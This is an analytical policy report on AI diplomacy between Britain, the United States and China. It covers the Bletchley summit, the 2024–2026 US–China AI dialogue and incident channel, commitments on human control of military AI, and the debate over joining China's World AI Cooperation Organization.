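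The summits stayed open to China, with mixed results. In Seoul in May 2024, Chinese officials took part in the ministers' session but did not sign its statement. In Paris, the agenda widened from safety to development and access, and China signed the closing statement while Britain and the United States refused. India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The Paris result is some evidence against the view that a narrow agenda is the easiest way to get Beijing's signature. China may be more willing to sign a broad text that fits its own themes than a narrow one that leads to outside scrutiny of its models.

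### British contact with China since 2025

Outside the network, Britain has continued to talk directly with China. The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The head of the ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side, which suggests that China treated the talks partly as a security matter. But the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose standards put core socialist values first, also took part.

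The Chinese government's published summary of the meeting mentions global governance, a United Nations digital compact and help for developing countries, but not bioweapons or loss of control. British officials may have raised both, since a government includes only what it wants known in such a summary. Still, the summary is much closer to Wu's message at Bletchley than to the agenda of Sunak's closed meeting.

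Britain has since treated AI as one of several areas for cooperation with China. In June 2026 Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, told her Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, that Britain wanted to expand cooperation in trade, finance, energy, climate and AI, according to ECNS's *China, UK pledge deeper cooperation at strategic dialogue in Beijing* (2026). At the same meeting Wang asked Britain to define its national security concerns "within reasonable bounds".

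Britain shares far more with its allies. The British and Canadian institutes will exchange information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models and explore joint evaluations under a partnership announced in October and set out in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Sensitive reports can be sent through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Britain's contact with China is diplomatic by comparison, and no joint testing of models appears in public accounts of it.

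China has begun to link the security dispute to cooperation on AI safety. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that China was highly likely to make frequent use of AI for hacking by 2028. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, answered that such claims would damage Britain's credibility in cooperation on AI safety, as Global Times reported in *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026). The response was mild, in that Beijing did not announce the end of any talks.

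### What half an invitation bought

The summit's most durable gain is probably a shared scientific report. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) records that the countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on what frontier AI can do and how it might cause harm. That shared report became the *International AI Safety Report*, the source of Xiao's three categories. Officials who disagree about censorship can at least use the same evidence when they argue about loss of control.

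Some supporters also claim a diplomatic gain. In The Diplomat's *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China*, Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI list Bletchley among the events that opened a "critical window of opportunity". Later that month, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. The summit may have helped, but the two governments had their own reasons to talk. Zhou, Ng and Tse also mention that Chinese and Western scientists had issued joint warnings before the summit, so growing Chinese concern about frontier AI can't simply be credited to Sunak.

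The summit seems to have given China little legitimacy. China took part publicly and its signature appeared next to Washington's, and its leaders have cited the summit with approval ever since. The argument that Britain became complicit in repression is weaker still, because Britain gave China no tool or method that its police could use. It is harder to judge whether cooperating on AI made Britain quieter about human rights. When the next British government reviewed its relations with Beijing in 2024, Singer expected it to avoid sensitive issues like human rights, but he did not attribute this to cooperation on AI, and trade is at least as likely a cause.

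Excluding China also had a drawback, because the institutes that compare methods for testing dangerous models do so without America's main competitor in building them. How much was lost depends on what China would have contributed, and nobody outside Beijing knows whether it would have opened its models to foreign testers. Truss's prediction is also untested, because China made no promise at Bletchley specific enough for anyone to show that it had been broken.

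Andy Burnham, British prime minister since July 2026, wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. China is a full G20 member, so Burnham cannot limit it to the opening day, as Britain did at Bletchley. He will need approval from both Washington and Beijing, according to a Politico analysis relayed by Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

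Burnham's central principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Xi accepted a military version of this principle in Shenzhen. But Burnham also said that the future of AI must be shaped by "elected governments serving the public", and China is unlikely to sign a compact with those words in it.

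## The US–China AI talks, 2024 to 2026

When the United States and China meet alone, they have to agree on the agenda. The United States can't leave China out of a session and continue with its allies, as Britain could at Bletchley. US and Chinese officials or leaders discussed AI in Geneva and Lima in 2024, and in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. The two governments easily kept human rights out of the published results but had much more difficulty keeping out trade and chips.

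### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Soon after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the mismatch to the governments' different aims for the meeting. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by the Cyberspace Administration and several ministries. Beijing seems to have treated AI much as it had treated climate, as a subject that could help steady the whole relationship. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and wanted a specialised channel for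 managing risk.

Both delegations went beyond a narrow agenda. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, which Geopolitechs takes to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese objected to the chip restrictions. The meeting produced no joint statement and no shared project. Singer counts it as a failure, while Geopolitechs thinks a calm discussion of AI between two rivals was itself a meaningful step. Even if the Geneva meeting failed, it is weak evidence against a narrow agenda, because the two governments did not try one.

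Biden and Xi made more progress at their last meeting, in Lima that November. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". The statement fits a narrow agenda well because it covers a single decision and does not address rights. It was also easy to agree to, since probably neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine. It includes no way to check compliance and does not specify how far a leader may rely on an AI system's warning before ordering a nuclear strike.

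### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's administration showed little interest in safety talks at first, and the two governments negotiated mainly over chips and computing power. New models seem to have changed that. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, according to Singer, and Bessent was warning that AI could help people launch large-scale attacks on American banks. Mythos also worried Chinese specialists, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

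Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said they had agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments (South China Morning Post, 2026). The White House had not yet announced one. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had talked about guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to impose them while the two countries were competing. He then said he wanted some anyway.

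Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. Like Xiao's heading for misuse, this description leaves out governments' own use of AI. According to Karson and Koh, he expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks, but the first session that China's commerce ministry has reported came four months later.

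### Two texts from Washington

That session took place in New York on 20 September 2026, during trade negotiations between Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. According to Report.az's *US, China hold successful talks on trade, AI* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He also said the new forum would be called the "US-China AI Dialogue".

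Xi arrived in Washington three days later. He urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* paraphrases Xi as also saying that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other". The remark was probably a complaint about export controls.

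The two governments then published parallel statements, separate texts in which each side gives its own account of what they agreed. They had used a similar device in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two AI passages together, and they differ only slightly.

| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
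| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The governments also gave different accounts of the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. When asked about it on 26 September, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the phrase used by the US side", as translated in Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The ministry did not adopt the phrase or deny that Xi had accepted it.

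This difference in names is mostly harmless because both refer to the same technology. The word "incident" is more likely to cause the kind of trouble *anquan* does, since both texts use it and neither defines it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent gave the dialogue a clearer purpose. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Singer had proposed a similar agenda in May. He would let officials compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. He would not let them share the prompts that draw sensitive data out of a model, or the specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into one. He also wants the US government to work closely with American developers so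 that the talks do not accidentally reveal secrets.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The September texts had promised another exchange in November. The leaders' meeting may have been that exchange, since neither government appears to have reported a separate session. Their agreement on military AI is known only from Bessent's interviews. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it.

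Bessent described the agreement in ways that imply different rules. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Suppose an officer orders an attack and sends out drones that choose their own targets. The first rule would probably forbid this because a machine decides whom to kill, but the second would allow it because a human launched the operation.

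The Chinese account is more general. According to Xinhua's readout (a government's published summary of a diplomatic meeting), quoted by Rediff, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The sentence does not mention the military or any agreement from Trump. It also suits a government with no interest in limiting surveillance, since a camera network that tracks dissidents for the police is under human control.

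The Shenzhen agreement covers more decisions than the Lima sentence but is less firm. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither government has said how human control would work. An officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds would still count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. Without clear limits, he warned, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

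### Trade, sanctions and Taiwan

The United States and China have so far handled the AI dialogue through the same channel as their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism and said follow-up work would go through the same mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent handles both subjects for the United States. His November speech presented the AI dialogue alongside new boards for trade and investment, as Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reported.

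Although the AI and trade talks share a negotiator, neither government has publicly made AI cooperation conditional on tariffs, which is what linkage would require. Still, a collapse of the trade talks would deprive the AI dialogue of its regular meeting. The two sides extended the trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November, according to Mint. After Shenzhen, analysts warned that an unfinished tariff deal and new chip curbs could strain relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

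The arrangement also has an advantage, because trade talks often bring senior officials from the two countries together and both leaders care about the result. The 2024 delegations, which dealt only with AI, met once and did not agree on a project.

At the Beijing summit, the two leaders agreed to start an AI dialogue despite several other disputes. Shortly before the summit, Washington sanctioned three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces, along with Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges against a Californian mayor for acting as an illegal Chinese agent (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026).

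The accusation of theft nearly became part of the agenda. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that intellectual property would be a main subject of the September summit, along with the risks of frontier AI. The passages on AI published after the summit do not mention intellectual property.

The AI texts also leave out Taiwan. Xi warned about the island at the Beijing summit, according to WOKV's live coverage, *The Latest* (2026). The White House then omitted Taiwan from its summary of the visit, as The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals* noted. Beijing's list of eight results from September has no item on Taiwan either. Both governments evidently found it easier to announce progress, including on AI, without mentioning their most dangerous dispute.

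### The case against trading chips for safety

Chips are the issue most likely to break the separation, because they are central to both the competition and the danger. Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease export controls on advanced chips in return for China's promise of stronger safety measures. Singer thinks Washington should reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. He also opposes a grand bargain to end the AI competition more broadly, calling it neither realistic nor desirable.

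His alternative depends on a change in China. At the time of Geneva, concern about extreme risks was one-sided, so Beijing could treat safety talks as a favour to Washington and ask for something in return. If both governments now fear the same dangers, neither needs concessions to discuss them. Karson and Koh reason the same way about the incident channel. They note that China has sought concessions for joining earlier arrangements, and they think the best protection against this is for both sides to see roughly equal risk. As evidence that this is happening, they cite Xi's recent warnings about "technological loss of control" and a 2025 national emergency plan that puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

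Another argument against the trade is that the United States would deliver its side of the bargain at once but might never find out whether China had kept its own. Washington cannot take the chips back once China has them, and Chinese companies can use them to train more capable models. A promise to test those models carefully is much harder for outsiders to check than a delivery of chips.

A supporter of a trade could answer that shared fear only produces measures that require little of either side, such as a hotline. Foreign inspections or limits on training would require much more of Beijing, and it might accept them only in return for something it badly wanted. This is reasonable, but it is unclear which chips would be enough. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders for it were few because the country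 was building its own supply. If he is right, Washington would have to offer a better chip, which would make the deal more dangerous.

The Trump administration has done the opposite. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The new measures covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese entities can rent computing power without importing hardware. Xi still met Trump and proposed working together on AI risks.

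This is fairly good evidence that the two governments can keep chips and safety separate, at least for a few days. It does not show that Beijing has accepted the restrictions. Xi also had a tariff deal to protect and a summit to host, and either would have been reason to go ahead with the meeting.

Bessent tried to keep the two subjects apart in public as well, saying that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". But in the same interview he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. By that reasoning, the chip controls that help preserve the lead are also a safety measure. Cai Cuihong's worry that Washington will stretch "AI security" to justify restrictions therefore has some basis.

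### Human rights and the word "respect"

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists what Beijing says the two leaders settled in September. The list includes the AI dialogue, tariff cuts, Iran's nuclear program, action against drug trafficking, and two giant pandas for a zoo in Atlanta. It does not mention human rights or Americans detained in China, and its only item about individual Americans concerns the search for the remains of missing servicemen.

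Beijing probably wouldn't publicize a discussion of political prisoners, so the list is poor evidence of what Trump raised in private. Still, the public record has changed since Geneva, where the American readout at least mentioned China's misuse of AI. The change may have little to do with AI diplomacy, since Trump prefers deals based on shared interests and might have said as little about rights if the two countries had never discussed AI.

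The first item on Beijing's list matters more for the boundary. In May the two governments agreed to build a relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing visit. In September they added "respect", a word the White House also used, Hindustan Times reported. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, then explained that for Beijing this includes respect for each country's choice of social system and for the other side's "core interests and major concerns", according to Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a paid supplement by the state-run China Daily.

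Under Wang's explanation, American criticism of one-party rule would breach the relationship. Washington accepted the word without publicly accepting his definition, so this looks like constructive ambiguity. But Guo Jiakun later described the AI dialogue as resting on the same three principles. The AI passage itself contains no position on how China governs, but a broader formula in the same set of results gives Beijing a way to object if an American official brings up surveillance in the dialogue. No public evidence shows that Beijing has used it this way, and an American official could still raise the subject.

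### Beijing's "pathway" to global governance

Each government has used the talks to support its own account of the AI race. After the Beijing summit, Trump said Xi had been "very surprised" at how well the United States had done. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared falling behind. They pointed to AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July.

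Beijing has also connected the dialogue to its plans for international rules. On 28 September Guo called engagement with Washington an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone. He added that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in a fairer system of global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China had taken the same position on the UN at Geneva in 2024, but this time Guo could present an agreement with the United States as a step in that direction.

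Washington publicly rejected this interpretation. According to Stan, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States opposed "a globalist scheme of control". At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. These statements make it hard for Beijing to claim that the United States has endorsed its plans.

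Beijing may still gain some standing from the talks. Governments deciding whose AI rules to follow can see that Washington treats China as one of two countries whose cooperation it needs. Trump said much the same to Fox News, describing the race as "mostly the two of us". But this recognition comes from China's capabilities at least as much as from the talks, and governments in Nairobi or Jakarta could have noticed those capabilities without any meeting in Washington.

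The next opportunity for an agreement is the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year. The United States is the host and has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new commitment is more likely to come from the two leaders' meeting than from the G20.

### What the incident channel does so far

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks, but neither government has announced that it is working or given an example of its use. It is also unclear who would answer it, another question that Stephen Wu raised in The Straits Times.

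Karson and Koh had answered several of these questions in a design they drafted before the September agreement. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which a system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance. It also leaves less room for censorship than the World Internet Conference's definition, because a government would have to stretch the words to claim that a banned opinion endangers life or property.

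They give four reasons why existing lines of communication are inadequate:

- **Speed:** the link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.
- **Expertise:** the people who answer may not be able to judge how serious a technical failure is.
- **Procedure:** the two governments have no shared definitions or routines for AI incidents.
- **Resilience:** China has let lines go unanswered during political crises.

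Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese hospital network by mistake. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with frontier developers, would collect the technical facts from the company. The State Department would send them in a notice to China's Foreign Ministry. The Cyberspace Administration, working with the ministry, could check whether the facts matched what the hospital was seeing. The notice would describe the event without assigning blame, and neither government would use the channel to exchange intelligence or argue about AI rules.

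Notification would be voluntary, so Washington could say nothing about the hospital. Karson and Koh accept this because they want an arrangement both governments will join quickly. They also concede that neither country has a well-developed system for reporting AI incidents at home, so a government may not know about an incident in time to report it.

Another weakness is that the channel would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state but would not deal with attribution. An official who sees an intrusion would still have to form some view of who caused it before deciding whether the channel applies. The government receiving a notice has the same difficulty, because a state that had carried out an attack could report it as an accident. The channel would give each side a claim to investigate, and its value depends on whether the technical details are good enough to test that claim.

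The choice of a Chinese partner for the channel raises the question of values again. The Cyberspace Administration has the necessary technical knowledge and access to senior leaders, but it also regulates political content. It is both a Party organ and a state body, and Karson and Koh suggest that it take part only as a state body. This would probably not satisfy a critic who objects to giving a censor official standing, since the same institution would still be taking part.

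Political disputes could still cut off the channel. Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run it because military contacts are especially easy to disrupt. After the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues and left the defence link unused. Karson and Koh also want regular exchanges between emergencies to keep the channel working, which might help officials build habits that survive a crisis. Civilian control alone is less reassuring. The Beijing–Washington hotline is meant for political leaders, yet American calls on it went unanswered after NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese plane collided near Hainan in 2001.

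## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the question of legitimacy

An organization now supports China's plans for global AI rules. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered there. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* noted that no major Western democracy joined. A democracy that wants to work with China on catastrophic risks could now join WAICO, observe it, or send experts to a single working group. Each option would help Beijing win acceptance for its wider approach to AI, but some would help more than others.

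### From proposal to founding agreement

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organization at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Early coverage, such as Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, described a body that would set standards on safety, ethics and interoperability for the Global South. According to a Reuters report cited in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), no country formally announced that it would join until the signing a year later. AI Central infers that Chinese diplomats had been working in private.

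The founders were China, Russia, 11 other Asian countries, ten African countries, four Latin American countries, Belarus and Serbia. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (dates from Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The members include Cuba, Myanmar and Nicaragua, but also countries with elected governments, such as Brazil, Senegal and South Africa, so calling it "a club of autocracies" is only partly accurate.

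WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to a summary of the founding agreement in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Any state may join, and the Council can create working groups and grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organization. The agreement commits the organization to the principles of the UN Charter and to respect for national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". A government could cite sovereignty or civilizational diversity to argue that outsiders should not judge how it treats its citizens.

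WAICO has three priorities:

- **Capacity building:** training people, sharing technology and doing joint research, so that developing countries benefit from AI.
- **Matching supply with demand:** connecting countries that need AI tools with those that can provide them, and building open-source projects together.
- **Support for the United Nations:** helping to carry out the UN's digital compact and development goals.

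The World AI Cooperation Organization's agreement mentions reducing risks and promoting safe AI, but does not list preventing a catastrophe among the organization's aims. *What is WAICO?*, in Financial Express, reports that the Shanghai conference went a little further, with a statement that supported guardrails for frontier models and defined limits for AI agents. Full membership is still a poor fit for an agenda limited to catastrophic risk, because a government that joined out of fear of losing control of AI would be joining a development organization that takes a position on sovereignty.

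### Guterres at the launch

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quoted him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had promoted at Bletchley. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

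AI Central thought the UN secretary-general's attendance gave the new body "a measure of international legitimacy" that a purely Chinese project would have lacked. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese outlet Caixin that WAICO stands outside the UN system. That made his attendance especially useful. China says the organization will support the UN, and his presence made it harder for critics to describe WAICO as a rival to it.

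But a secretary-general's speech does not bind the UN's members, and Xinhua had reason to select his warmest lines. Ten days earlier, Guterres had opened the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 193 member states took part. His remark about a seat for every nation describes that meeting much better than an organization with 29 founders. His presence is good evidence that he was willing to treat WAICO as a normal international body, but weak evidence that he endorsed China's views on sovereignty or speech.

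### Standing with citizens at home

Foreign participation could improve the Chinese government's standing with its own citizens, raise its status among other governments, or make third countries more willing to accept its rules. Critics often call all of these "legitimacy", but one can happen without the others. For example, a Chinese viewer may feel proud to see foreign officials in Shanghai while a ministry in Nairobi ignores what those officials agree.

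Some research on domestic standing concerns state visits. In *State Visits and Leader Survival*, Malis and Smith (2021) used data on US diplomatic visits and found that foreign leaders who met the American president were less likely to lose office afterwards. They argue that a visit publicly shows Washington's support for a leader, which deters rivals at home from trying to remove them. However, presidents may avoid leaders who already look likely to fall, which would produce a similar pattern even if visits had no effect.

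The mechanism needs a powerful visitor, a public display of support and a leader whose rivals are watching for signs of weakness. A meeting of specialists on how to test a model has none of these. Xi also does not depend on American backing to stay in power, whereas a leader who relies on American aid or troops might. If the finding applies to AI diplomacy at all, it applies better to Trump's meetings with Xi than to a technical working group.

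Refusing to attend can also help the Chinese government at home. In *Citizens and Condemnation* (2019), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found that foreign criticism of China's human rights record can backfire when it comes from a rival such as the United States, because Chinese citizens may see it as an attack on their country and become less critical of conditions there. The Party can therefore gain from letting the public hear some foreign criticism.

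A loud boycott of WAICO on human rights grounds would resemble the criticism in his research, and Chinese media could present it as American hostility to China's development. But attending would not necessarily reduce support for the Party, since seeing a foreign delegation on the news is different from hearing criticism. Democracies can also still have other reasons to criticize, such as supporting the victims.

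A survey experiment could test the question more directly. Researchers would randomly give each Chinese respondent one of three news reports about the same AI safety meeting: one with no foreign participants, one with American scientists and one with an American cabinet secretary. They would then ask respondents how much they trust their government to manage AI. If only the cabinet secretary changed the answers, democracies could send scientists with little worry about this effect. Researchers would have to allow for respondents who were afraid to criticize the government.

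### Status among governments

Diplomatic status is easier to observe, since governments publicize who attends. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference. According to Xinhua, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI.

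Most of those 102 delegations did not sign the agreement, which suggests that governments can attend a Chinese AI event without other states assuming they have joined. Each delegation still adds to the number that Shanghai advertises.

Membership is a stronger form of recognition and can have practical consequences. *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2023) challenges the older assumption that international organizations mostly encourage democracy, and links membership of organizations composed largely of autocracies to more durable authoritarian rule. Cause and effect are hard to separate here too, because secure autocrats may be the ones who form lasting organizations with each other.

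This research is more relevant to WAICO than the work on state visits is, because WAICO is a standing organization with many authoritarian members. But its plans so far concern training and access to AI, and it is too new to have a record of helping any government stay in power. The content of the training matters, since a course on monitoring social media could help a police state much more than a course on forecasting floods would.

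The result is a poor guide to what happens when an outsider sends two biologists to a working group, because the biologists would give other members no money, votes or diplomatic protection. A democracy that became a full member would be harder to classify, because it would make the organization less authoritarian on average but would also lend its name to the other members' projects.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, is mainly worried about membership. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views, he accused Serbia of "lending early legitimacy" to a body built to normalize Beijing's alternative to rights-based AI governance. His criticism fits a European state that signed the founding agreement, but it would apply much less to a government that sent a scientist to compare tests for dangerous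 capabilities.

### Whether third countries accept the rules

The effect on third countries matters most for China's wider model, because rules on surveillance or content can spread to places where Beijing has no direct authority. A month before the signing, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the proposal with 14 other AI bodies, laws and declarations, using public documents to record who could join each one, how developed its institutions were and which principles it stressed. Most of the team work at Tsinghua University.

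They summarized the principles in a single score:

*orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)*

Each item counts for 0, 0.5 or 1 point, depending on how much a body emphasizes it. Attention to the development gap counts for 0 to 2 points, and formal organization for 0 to 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

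| Body | Who may join | Orientation | Development | Formal organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 2 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | A club | −1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0 | 3 |

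WAICO now has a founding agreement, a Secretariat and a list of members, so its low score for formal organization is already out of date. Guey and colleagues' main finding has held up better. They concluded that no existing organization both focused on development and admitted any state without a test of values.

The orientation score can't show whether WAICO would be willing to work on catastrophic risks while leaving rights aside, because it puts rights and safety on the same side. An organization devoted only to preventing engineered pandemics would get the same score as one devoted only to free speech.

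Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, impose no political conditions on members, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, which ties its work to human rights and democratic values. The first two predictions have come true so far. The third is roughly right, but Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both organizations.

Other members also work with both China and the West. Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes that grew out of Bletchley. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, in June, according to Tanner and colleagues. Its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. These governments seem to be seeking partners on both sides, so their signatures are weak evidence that they accept China's rules. A democracy's presence in WAICO would probably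 matter less to them than what each side offers.

Rules can spread without anyone formally accepting them. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by RCC, a communications body whose members include several former Soviet states, lists harmonizing technical standards as one of WAICO's functions. A health ministry that builds its patient service on a Chinese model, with Chinese engineers and training, may, for example, keep the model's default restrictions on political topics because changing them costs money. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, expects norms to spread mainly through infrastructure and models rather than documents.

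Caster thinks WAICO could instead train officials and build networks until China's approach looks normal, and that its members would then promote that approach in more influential forums. Guey and colleagues expect something similar but are much less alarmed. They think WAICO may work as "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a common position before taking it to the UN. If so, UN votes and drafts over the next few years would be better evidence of WAICO's influence than the number of countries that have signed.

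### Joining, observing or sending experts

Full membership would give Beijing the most. A democracy that joined would sign an agreement that includes China's preferred language on sovereignty and share responsibility for the Council's decisions. Blablová notes that little is known about how WAICO will work or be funded. A government that joined now would be endorsing the organization before learning what it does.

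Observer status would concede less. An observer could hear what members were planning and report it to its government without signing the founding agreement. But the Council grants observer status, so a democracy would have to accept it from a body that China created. China could also list the country as a participant, and few people reading the list would know that it had declined to sign the agreement.

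Sending experts to a safety working group would give away the least, and it comes closest to a narrow agenda. The Council has the power to create such a group, but it does not appear to have announced one, and it is unclear whether experts from non-member states could take part. A government that sent them could set several conditions:

- The invitation names a specific danger, such as models that help people grow pathogens, instead of "AI safety" in general.
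- The experts speak for a technical institute and have no authority to approve political texts.
- Each side publishes its own account of the meeting, so that WAICO cannot attribute its principles to the visitors.
- The government continues to criticize surveillance and censorship elsewhere.

Publicity would be harder to control. China's vice minister attended Bletchley without appearing in the official group photograph, and a democracy could ask for similar treatment in Shanghai. But China decides what its state media publish, and a picture of a British scientist under a WAICO banner might reach more people than the technical report. Such a picture would probably add a little to China's diplomatic status and have much less effect on its standing at home or on which rules third countries adopt.

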